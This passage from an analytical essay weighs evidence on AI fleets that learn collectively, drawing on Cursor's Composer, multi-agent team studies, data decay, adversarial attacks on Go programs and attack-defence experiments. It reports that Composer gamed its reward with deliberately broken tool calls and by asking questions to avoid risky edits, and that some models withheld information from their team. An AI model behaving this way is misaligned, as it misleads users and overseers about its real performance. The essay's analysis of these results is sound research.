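Cursor's coding assistant is the clearest example of a commercial fleet that learns from its work. The company first used live training on Tab, its autocomplete feature, and then on Composer. Jackson and colleagues explain that a simulation can reproduce the computer an agent runs on fairly well, but not the person instructing it. Live training avoids this problem by using real users.

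Releasing a new version every five hours keeps training nearly on-policy, meaning the model learns from its own recent behaviour rather than an older version's. But the signal is noisy, so each update needs a large batch of interactions, and a small group of users might not supply enough in five hours.

Cursor tested Composer 1.5 by giving different versions to different users. Kept edits rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and latency, the delay before users get a response, fell by 10.3%. Cursor does not report the starting rates or the number of users.

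Besides making deliberately broken tool calls, Composer learned a subtler way to exploit the reward. The reward depended partly on Composer's edits, with no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. This would have made edits much rarer, but Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

The second exploit is a reason for caution about the main result. Users will keep a larger share of the edits from an assistant that attempts only safe ones, even if it hasn't become better at programming. Jackson and colleagues argue that it is harder to cheat users than a benchmark, because users are trying to get real work done. That protects the fleet only if the company measures what users want and watches for side effects.

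Cursor's later results don't show how much learning from live users contributed. Composer 2 scored 61.3 on the company's own benchmark, compared with 44.2 for Composer 1.5, according to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). But Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, an outside model with about a trillion weights, and trained it further on code. The reinforcement learning took place in simulated coding sessions, not with live users.

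According to the Composer 2 report, Cursor sent only the changes in the weights to the machines running the model after each training step. Compressed, these changes came to a few gigabytes, compared with about two terabytes for the full weights. Updating a large fleet can therefore require sending much less data than the size of the model suggests.

Jackson and colleagues mention that use of coding models has grown 10- to 100-fold. That growth would have been a good opportunity to measure g, but their comparison doesn't vary the number of users whose interactions train the model. They also plan to tailor Composer to particular organisations, which would create pools of different sizes, but those pools would also do different work.

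### An experiment that would isolate fleet size

Cursor could measure g with live users more easily than a car company could. Identical copies of Composer would each learn only from a different random group of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 users. Using several groups of 1,000 would show how much the results depend on which users are in a group. All the copies would get the same number of updates on the same days. After a few months, Cursor would let other randomly chosen users try each copy, and programmers would judge the finished work without knowing which copy had produced it. Their reviews would expose an assistant that had only learned to avoid difficult edits.

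Keeping the computing equal across groups is awkward because the smallest group produces a hundredth of the data. Its copy of the model could train on the same interactions many times, but they would become outdated as the model changed. Cursor could run the experiment twice, once with equal computing and once with each interaction used only once. Comparing the results would show how much of the larger groups' advantage a smaller group could make up by training longer on its own data.

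A car company would struggle to measure the result. If cars have one major collision per six million miles, each of two groups would have to drive about nine billion miles for an 80% chance of detecting a 10% difference in collision rates at the usual significance level. That is nearly as far as Tesla's supervised cars drove in North America in a year. The company would have to rely on more frequent events, such as emergency braking, which Tesla already tracks, but these may not fall at the same rate as serious crashes. It could also train one model on 100 hours from each of 1,000 cars and another on one hour from each of 100,000 cars. With total hours equal, any difference between the models would come from the number of cars and the variety of their data.

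Researchers could repeat the door experiment with 1, 4, 16 and 64 robot arms, giving every group the same number of days and the same amount of computing. The task would have to be much harder than opening one door, because 64 arms would soon have nothing left to learn about a task that two arms could master in an afternoon.

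## Coordination cost measured in teams of AI agents

Cars and coding assistants mostly work alone, so their fleets offer little evidence about coordination cost. Researchers measure it by giving a task to a team of agents and comparing the team's result with a single agent's. Most of these teams start each task with no memory of the last one, so their results don't show the effect of pooled learning.

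### Five ways to organise the same model

*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* is the journal version of Kim, Gu and colleagues' comparison of teams and single agents (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). They ran 260 configurations, each combining one of five designs, a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, and one of six benchmarks ranging from web research to software repair. Prompts, tools and intended computing budgets stayed the same.

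A single agent does everything in sequence. In an independent team, three agents work in parallel and a final step joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralised team, an orchestrator gives work to three other agents for up to five rounds and checks what they return. In a decentralised team, three agents debate for three rounds and settle on an answer. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but the other agents can also message each other.

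The table gives averages from the April 2026 revision of the preprint by Kim and colleagues. The success rates cover the four benchmarks in the original version.

| Design | Turns per task | Overhead | Error amplification | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 7.2 | 0% | 1.0 | 46.6% |
| Independent | 11.4 | 58% | 17.2 | 37.0% |
| Decentralised | 26.1 | 263% | 7.8 | 47.7% |
| Centralised | 27.7 | 285% | 4.4 | 46.3% |
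| Hybrid | 44.3 | 515% | 5.1 | 45.2% |

Overhead is the number of extra turns a team takes, as a percentage of the single agent's turns. Error amplification is an estimate, from the agents' logs, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. It is lower for centralised teams because the orchestrator catches some mistakes before they reach the final answer. The figure of 17 for independent teams does not mean they failed 17 times as often as single agents. They failed 63% of tasks instead of 53%, or about 1.2 times as many.

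The teams and single agents may not have had equal token budgets. Kim and colleagues matched reasoning tokens at about 4,800 per attempt, but their figures for successes per 1,000 tokens imply that hybrid teams used nearly five times as many tokens as single agents. Perhaps the matching left out messages, in which case the comparison favours the teams. Even then, only decentralised teams succeeded more often than single agents, by about one percentage point.

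### When extra agents stop helping

How well one agent does alone best predicts whether a team helps. Once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, adding agents rarely raises the score, because the team has fewer failures to fix and more successes to spoil. For example, a team might complete 18% of the tasks that a single agent would fail, and fail 22% of the tasks that the agent would complete. If the single agent succeeds 20% of the time, the team succeeds 30% of the time. If the single agent succeeds 70% of the time, the team succeeds 60% of the time. At these rates, the team and the single agent do equally well when the single agent succeeds 45% of the time.

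Kim and colleagues report that the threshold correctly predicted the effect of adding agents in 94% of tests on software repair and command-line work, covering 16 model-benchmark pairs. The published scores give the same result, 15 out of 16, if a team counts as helping whenever the best of the four team designs beats the single agent.

Comparing the best of four teams with one single agent favors the teams. Each score comes from only 20 tasks, so the best team would usually beat an equally good single agent by luck. The best team outscored the single agent in all nine cases where the single agent was weak, but this is therefore poor evidence that teams help. The seven cases with strong single agents are more informative, because in six of them no team design did better. The exception was GPT-5 at software repair, where the best team scored 70% and the single agent 65%.

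Kim and colleagues also fitted an equation that predicts success from the model's ability, the number of tools and measures such as overhead. On configurations left out of the fitting, it explains 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). An earlier version, which they reported in January 2026, was based on 180 configurations and four benchmarks and had an R² of 0.513.

The original preprint emphasised a penalty for inefficient teams on tasks with many tools. In the revision, the standardised coefficient for this penalty also shrank, from −0.330 to −0.096. The effect of the single agent's success rate passes a test that allows for similarities between results from the same benchmark, but the penalty does not. The preprint presented its formula as a universal equation, whereas the journal version calls the threshold a "practical selection rule rather than a universal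 scaling principle".

The equation correctly predicted the best design for 87% of held-out configurations, but it did worse with newer models. It predicted that hybrid teams would be best at web research with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash, but they weren't best with any of the three. With each model, some kind of team still beat the single agent. The single agents had success rates of 34% to 45%.

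Pooled lessons make each agent better on its own, which pushes more tasks past the threshold where teams stop helping. Successful pooling would then favour agents that share lessons but work separately over large collectives that work closely together, unless the company keeps moving its agents to harder tasks.

Greater ability doesn't guarantee better teamwork. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* tested eight language models in a setting where agents lost nothing by sharing information and were told to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible group performance, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Several capable models withheld information, and small rewards for sharing helped with this. Explicit protocols roughly doubled the performance of models that had failed for lack of competence. A company that relies on agents to report what they learn may need similar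 measures.

### Teams that remember earlier tasks

*Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing pooled learning and coordination cost together, because its teams kept a memory from task to task. The memory stores a record of each task and its lessons. Every few tasks, the system groups records with similar lessons and turns any group with at least two successes into a general procedure. It also tracks which agents are good at what.

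Wu and colleagues gave 16 research tasks, one after another, to teams of one, three, five and seven agents. Each task's score is the average of a mark for the quality of the result and a mark for communication and planning. The table shows a lifetime score, which summarises performance over the whole sequence.

| Model | 1 agent | 3 agents | 5 agents | 7 agents | Tokens per task, 7 agents relative to 1 |
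|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.6 | 62.2 | 6.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.0 | 54.5 | 57.8 | 58.8 | 6.7 times |
| Qwen3-next-80B | 35.6 | 34.5 | 43.3 | 55.1 | 6.2 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.2 | 59.2 | 58.5 | 61.0 | 5.0 times |

Teams of seven agents scored higher than a single agent with every model, but Claude's score peaked at five agents, and two other models' scores dipped slightly at one increase in team size. Most of the gains came from higher communication scores. From one agent to seven, the score for the research result rose by about one point for Claude and DeepSeek and fell by 0.6 for Qwen3-32B. Only Qwen3-next improved substantially on this score, from 61.0 to 75.7. The communication score is also hard to interpret for a lone agent, which has nobody to communicate with.

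The lifetime score is a poor measure of learning. To calculate it, Wu and colleagues took the average score after each task and then averaged those averages:

lifetime score = average of (S₁), (S₁ + S₂)/2, (S₁ + S₂ + S₃)/3, …

The first task's score, S₁, appears in every term, while the last task's score appears only in the final term. Over 16 tasks, the first task therefore counts for 21% of the lifetime score and the last for only 0.4%. The first three tasks count for 48%, even though the system completed them before it first turned its records into general procedures.

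A plain average over tasks gives later performance its full weight. By that measure, teams of seven agents still lead single agents with every model, but the lead is only between a third and just over half as large as it is in lifetime score. With Claude, for example, the lead falls from 4.4 points to 2.3. Unless the two measures treat failed runs differently, the larger teams were furthest ahead at the start, and lone agents later caught up somewhat. If larger teams learned faster, one would expect their lead to grow.

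Wu and colleagues didn't test the different team sizes without memory, so they can't separate what the teams learned from what they gained by having more agents. Memory probably doesn't explain the largest gain, which was Qwen3-next's, because adding memory slightly lowered that model's lifetime score on the full set of 100 research tasks, from 50.1 to 49.5. The grading adds uncertainty too, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the results, including its own.

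### Private and shared memories

Wu and colleagues also compared ways of distributing memory, using Qwen3-32B on 100 coding tasks. The lifetime score was 48.0 without any memory, 49.4 when each agent kept a private memory, 48.6 when the team shared one, and 46.9 when agents kept their own records but shared procedures.

Sharing memory gained 0.6 points over no memory, less than half the gain from private memories. But the finished code scored 46.8 with shared memory and 49.2 with none. Wu and colleagues suggest that agents in different roles needed different lessons. Advice from an agent that writes code can mislead one that checks it. This resembles negative transfer, and it fits ShareMem's result that pooling adds little when agents already have relevant experience of their own.

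However, private memories had an advantage only when the system wrote new procedures every five tasks. At intervals of two, ten and twenty tasks, agents with private memories scored between 45.1 and 47.3, below the team with no memory. Changing the interval therefore affected scores more than switching between private and shared memory, and some of the advantage may come from picking the best of four settings.

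### Linear or quadratic growth

In the universal scalability law, the denominator is the total agent time a group spends on a job, relative to a single agent. Tokens or turns per task are a rough substitute, but they leave out time spent waiting. The time per agent levels off if the total grows linearly with the number of agents, but keeps rising if every pair of agents adds coordination time.

In Wu and colleagues' figures, total token use appears to grow linearly with team size. Claude used about 54,000 tokens per agent alone, 47,000 in a team of three, 56,000 in a team of five and 49,000 in a team of seven. None of the other models used more tokens per agent in a team of seven than alone. Even linear growth greatly increases the tokens used per task when the whole team works on one task. Single agents could have completed more than six tasks, at slightly lower quality, with the tokens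 that seven Claude agents used on one.

Kim and colleagues found faster growth. With n agents, they estimated

turns per task = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

The fitted curve is closer to quadratic than linear and predicts about 157 turns for ten agents. But it was fitted to the averages of the five designs, nearly all of which come from runs with one to four agents. Much of the growth may therefore reflect differences in how much the designs communicate. With three agents, an independent team took 11.4 turns and a decentralised team took 26.1. Wu and colleagues kept the communication structure fixed and changed only the number of agents, so their data better shows how cost grows with team size.

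Teams of seven are still too small to rule out a pairwise coordination cost that would matter in a large collective. Suppose each agent's exchanges with each other member add 0.1% of a single agent's work. In a team of seven, that totals about 4% of one agent's work, too little to notice in Wu's figures. In a team of a thousand, it totals the work of 999 agents.

Kim and colleagues also tested Google models in teams of up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents and worse with more. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked with fewer agents, and centralised teams gained little beyond five. Kim and colleagues leave open whether much larger collectives would organise themselves better or lose even more to communication. Coordination cost might also grow differently if agents exchanged internal representations instead of words, as Patel imagines.

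The measurements with up to 500 agents in *Reasoning-Aware Prompt Orchestration* cover messages and computing time, not improvement from one task to the next. Flint et al. (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, study how a group's size affects collective misalignment, a separate question from whether larger groups get better at their work. ShareMem measured the benefit of pooled experience among 20 simulated users, but the users' agents had no joint task to coordinate.

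### Varying team size and pooling separately

To test pooled learning against coordination cost, researchers would have to vary team size and pool size independently. They could run 1,024 copies of one model in each of twelve conditions, combining four team sizes (1, 4, 16 and 64) with three ways of handling lessons: agents keep them to themselves, pool them in groups of 64, or pool them across all 1,024. The conditions would then include teams of four that can learn from the 1,020 agents outside their team, and teams of 64 that work together without pooling lessons.

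Every team would work through several hundred tasks in random order. The tasks would need to be large enough to divide among 64 agents, connected enough to require coordination, and easy for a program to check. Every 50 tasks, the researchers would test the agents on new problems, with and without their stored lessons, to separate learning from changes in task difficulty. They would count all tokens and waiting time, including those used to maintain the shared memory. They would also have to repeat the runs with the largest pool, because 1,024 agents that share everything count as a single observation.

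Suppose agents that work alone and don't share lessons each produce 1 unit of work per hour. Pooling lessons among all 1,024 agents raises output to 2 units each, which implies a learning elasticity of 0.1. Without pooling, coordination in teams of 16 lowers output from 1 unit to 0.6. If the two effects are independent, agents in teams of 16 that pool their lessons should each produce 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 units. A result of 0.9 would mean that pooling helps less in teams, perhaps because agents queue for the memory or learn lessons that don't fit their roles. A result of 1.5 would mean that shared lessons also make coordination easier, for example by giving all the agents the same conventions.

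Claude used about 50,000 tokens per task in Wu's experiment. If each agent used that many, running 500 tasks in all twelve conditions would take about 307 billion tokens and cost about $2.5 million at $8 per million tokens. A smaller version with 64 agents per condition, teams of 1, 4 and 16, private or pooled lessons, and 100 tasks would cost about $15,000. It could show whether pooling is worth more or less in larger teams, but would probably miss a pairwise coordination cost as small as 0.1%.

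## Pooled learning against opponents who adapt

Fraudsters who target a bank change their methods in response to what its instances learn, unlike the tasks in those team experiments. Once the instances can spot one trick, the fraudsters look for another, so the lesson becomes less useful.

A non-stationary environment is one whose rules change over time. It drifts if the same changes would have happened whatever the collective did. For example, customers move from cards to phone payments whether or not the bank's instances have learned anything about cards. An adaptive opponent changes because of what the collective does.

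### Why popular lessons attract counters

An opponent gains most by defeating the lessons that most instances follow, so a rule that is safe in a small collective can be worth attacking in a large one. Suppose it costs a gang $10,000 to find a way round one of the bank's fraud rules, and before the bank reacts, the gang can steal $20 through each instance that follows the rule. With ten instances, the gang would steal only $200, so the attack wouldn't be worthwhile. With a thousand, it would steal $20,000 and make a profit of $10,000.

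Evolutionary biologists call a similar pattern frequency-dependent selection, in which a strategy's success depends on how common it is. When a species spreads widely, other species gain more from specialising against it. That specialisation erodes its advantage and leaves room for species with different strengths.

The comparison with AI collectives is only an analogy, and it applies only to lessons that an opponent can counter. A rule that treats payments at 3 a.m. as suspicious stops working once thieves change their hours. No opponent is trying to get around the rule to open a dispute before cancelling a lost card, so that rule doesn't become less effective any faster when more instances follow it.

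### How much useful experience a fleet can hold

Suppose each of N instances gains experience at a rate e, and a share d of the value of all stored experience disappears in each period. Then

next stock = stock − d × stock + N × e

The stock grows as long as the gain is larger than the loss. It stops growing when d × stock equals N × e, so it settles at

useful stock = N × e / d

If a thousand instances each record ten useful cases a day and the pooled stock loses 1% of its value a day, the stock levels off at the equivalent of a million fresh cases. Doubling the fleet would raise this to two million. If opponents then double the rate of loss to 2%, the stock falls back to one million.

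If larger fleets attract more opposition, d rises with N. Suppose the daily loss is 1% plus another 1% for every 10,000 instances. A fleet of 10,000 then settles at five million cases and a fleet of 100,000 at about nine million, so ten times as many instances increase the number of cases by only 82%. Under this formula, the total never exceeds ten million, however large the fleet becomes.

The effect on errors depends on the scaling exponent a:

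reducible error = constant × (d / (N × e))^a

If opponents double d, reducible error rises by 7% when a is 0.1 and by 23% when a is 0.3. If they raise d tenfold, the error rises by 26% when a is 0.1 and roughly doubles when a is 0.3. A low exponent a therefore makes a large fleet less valuable, but also makes losing old experience less harmful.

This calculation probably understates what an opponent can do, because it treats errors as random. A fraudster who finds one kind of request that the bank always gets wrong can choose to send only requests of that kind.

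### How fast text loses its value

In *Time and the Value of Data*, Valavi, Hestness and colleagues (2022) measured how quickly drift alone makes data less useful. They trained small language models, with about 45 million weights, on Reddit posts from different periods between 2006 and 2018, then tested every model on every period. For each old dataset, they calculated how much text from the test period would have produced an equally good model. After about seven years, 100 megabytes of text was only as useful for training as 50 megabytes of current text.

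The rate depends heavily on the subject. A companion study, *Time Dependency, Data Flow, and Competitive Advantage* (2021), estimated how long text from individual Reddit forums takes to lose half its value.

| Forum | Half-life in years |
|---|---|
| History | Over 100 |
| Technology | 12.8 |
| All of Reddit | 8.2 |
| Politics | 4.6 |
| World news | 3.0 |
| Hockey | 2.8 |

At the yearly decay rates behind these figures, the steady-state formula gives a useful stock of about twelve years' worth of data for Reddit as a whole and about four for hockey. A company with forty years of hockey talk would have little advantage over one with ten.

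A constant d is a simplification, however. The value of political text from October 2012 fell mostly in 2015, as the next US presidential election approached. Valavi and colleagues prove that even an infinite amount of outdated data is worth only a finite amount of fresh data. A constant rate of loss can't produce this result, because any fixed share of an infinite stock is still infinite, so a large archive must lose a greater share of its value than a small one. Adding old data can also make a model worse, so a company may do better to delete some of it or give it less weight.

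They conclude that a growing company should rely less on old data and more on new data. This partly favours large collectives, because they collect the most new data. But a newcomer with enough recent data could match a firm with a lead in experience, which weakens Patel's argument that such a firm would be hard to catch.

Reddit's users weren't trying to make their posts hard to predict, so these half-lives aren't evidence about opponents who adapt. The study also used small models and a single task, predicting the next word.

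### Superhuman Go programs and their opponents

The clearest experiments with adaptive opponents come from the board game Go. KataGo, a free program far stronger than any human player, learned mainly by playing against itself. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. The adversary played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves.

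The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, after training with about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. Yet it plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it. It gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time.

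KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of the program's practice games from positions of this kind. By May 2023, a new version using a modest amount of search won all 50 of its test games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the improved program, even when that program used much more search. The extra training would take one chip 1,155 days, or a thousand chips little more than a day if they could share the work perfectly, whereas Reddit's text took years to lose half its value.

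Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. The table shows how often the defended programs lost and how many search steps they made before each move.

| Defence | Losses to the original attack | Losses to a newly trained attack |
|---|---|---|
| Practice from positions chosen by people | None | 91% (512 steps) |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent at most | 81% (512 steps), 4% (4,096 steps) |
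| A different type of neural network | 2.5% (512 steps) | 78% (65,536 steps) |

The new attacks on the first two defences needed only about 5% or 6% of the computing spent on the defended program. Most of the reliable attacks were new versions of the same ring trick. People can see the similarity, and even a novice can learn to defend against all the versions, but the networks handled each as a separate problem.

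The defences still helped. Successful attacks took more computing, and the program that had been through nine rounds was much harder to beat when it searched further ahead. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computing. In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to stop them. They suggest that a program trained on a large enough collection of attacks might become fully robust, though none of theirs did.

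Go shows that pooled learning can leave gaps even when the pool is large. KataGo learned from a vast number of games, but games between its copies rarely included the positions that would defeat them. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration. A larger fleet of similar copies would have the same gap in its experience. However, the experiment is harsher than most real contests in one respect, because the attacker could practise indefinitely against a program that never changed.

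### How AlphaStar's league searched for weaknesses

A collective can supply its own opponents. In rock-paper-scissors, a player that trains only against the latest version of itself might switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without becoming harder to beat. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which defeated professional players of the strategy game StarCraft II, reduced this problem by training against a varied population of agents called a league.

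*Minimax Exploiter* (2023) describes three kinds of agent in the league. Main agents learned to beat a wide range of opponents, including older versions of themselves. Main exploiters looked only for weaknesses in the main agents, while league exploiters looked for weaknesses shared by the whole league. When an exploiter found a winning trick, the exploiter joined the pool of opponents and the main agents had to learn to counter the trick.

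The training program chose opponents according to how often they won. If an opponent's chance of being chosen is proportional to the square of its win rate, one that beats the main agent half the time is chosen 25 times as often as one that beats it 10% of the time. *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021) adds that the program periodically reset the exploiters to an early version trained on expert play. This kept them from all converging on the same strategy.

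The extra agents considerably increased the resources needed for training. *TStarBot-X* (2020) rebuilt the league, and a single training period for the exploiters took more than ten days. Wang and colleagues list leagues among the methods that might make Go programs harder to exploit, but they didn't test a league.

A large collective can spare instances to play its opponents more easily than a small one can. If a bank assigns 50 instances to play fraudsters, they take up half of a fleet of 100 but only 0.005% of a fleet of a million, and every copy can learn from what they find. But if the 50 run on the same weights as the rest of the fleet, they may overlook the same kinds of fraud.

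### One weakness and one repair for every copy

When all copies are alike, an attack that works on one probably works on all of them, but a repair made for one also protects the others. Which of these effects matters more depends partly on how the attacker proceeds.

Suppose each attacked instance has a 1% chance of noticing that something is wrong. An attacker who targets one instance at a time will make about 100 attacks, on average, before an instance raises the alarm. That is an entire fleet of 100 but only 0.1% of a fleet of 100,000, so a shared warning protects a greater share of a larger fleet. Sharing warnings doesn't help if the attacker strikes all 100,000 instances in the same minute, because the warning comes too late, or if the instances all overlook the same sign.

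Speed matters as much as size. Suppose the attacker needs A days to find a new attack after each repair, and the collective needs D days to notice the attack, learn a defence and release it to every copy. Then

share of time exposed = D / (A + D)

If the attacker needs ten days (A) and the bank needs two (D), the fleet is exposed 17% of the time. If the bank completed its whole response in five hours, the length of Cursor's training cycle, the figure would fall to 2%. If the attacker needs one day and the bank needs ten, it rises to 91%. Making both sides twice as fast does not change the percentage. An attacker with several attacks in reserve can use the next one as soon as the bank blocks the previous one, so the fleet stays exposed until the reserve runs out.

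A larger fleet may detect an attack sooner, but it doesn't shorten the time needed to train and test a defence. Skipping the tests would save time but could send a faulty defence to every copy.

The number of attacks that each repair covers matters too. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) considers a defender who tries out possible attacks at random and repairs each weakness it finds. If there are M equally likely attacks and each repair stops only one, finding them all takes on average

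M × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/M) trials

For 1,000 attacks, this is about 7,500 trials. If the attacks fall into ten families of equal size and one repair stops a whole family, about 29 trials are enough. For people, the ring trick in Go is one such family, but KataGo had to learn many of the attacks in it separately.

Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In *Foundation Model Self-Play* (2025), models wrote attackers that tried to get a secret password out of a guarded chatbot, then wrote better guards. Within ten rounds, none of the attackers in the test could get the password. But these attackers came from an earlier stage and didn't adapt to the new guards, so this was the easy case that Tseng and colleagues describe.

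In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (2026), AI agents attacked and repaired software with flaws that weren't publicly known, and the attacker could respond to repairs. The defender changed the code in 117 rounds, and the attacker won 115 of them. In one round, a test confirmed that the repair had stopped the original attack, but the attacker read the repair and found a way past it. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they aren't 117 independent trials. Attackers also can't usually read the changes to a company's private model, and the experiment didn't include a fleet that pooled warnings from many targets. Still, the results suggest that one observed attack often provides too little information to protect every copy for long.

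### Ukraine's pool of battlefield data

Ukraine is pooling data for AI in a war against an opponent who adapts. By January 2026 it had collected millions of hours of drone footage, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine to share wartime combat data with allies to help train AI*. That month it announced a secure "Dataroom" where Ukrainian defence companies can train and test their models, as Gosselin-Malo (2026) reported in *Ukraine feeds sensitive military data to Palantir AI for training*.

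In August, Britain became the first foreign partner to gain access to Avengers AI Labs, a Ukrainian platform for training AI on battlefield data. Ukraine's defence ministry says that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help identify about 70% of enemy targets in real time (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*). Up to 12 British companies can train models on five million frames of combat footage, but the data can't leave the protected system (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine is opening access to 5 million frames of real combat*).

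The platform's managers update the data continuously. Defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov described the aim as beating Russia in every technological cycle, according to StartupCafe's *Ucraina va oferi date reale de război startup-urilor de apărare* ("Ukraine will offer real war data to defence start-ups"). The continuous updates fit the steady-state formula, in which a side has to keep collecting data because its old data keeps losing value.

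The 70% figure can't be used to judge how much pooling helped, because it comes from one side in the war and the ministry gives no comparison with models trained on a single unit's footage. The ministry could make that comparison. It could also use Valavi's method to measure how fast the data loses value, for example by training models on January's footage and testing them on August's. The measured loss would reflect both Russia's adaptation and ordinary drift, such as the change from snow to summer leaves. Comparing footage from the same season in different years would remove some of that drift.
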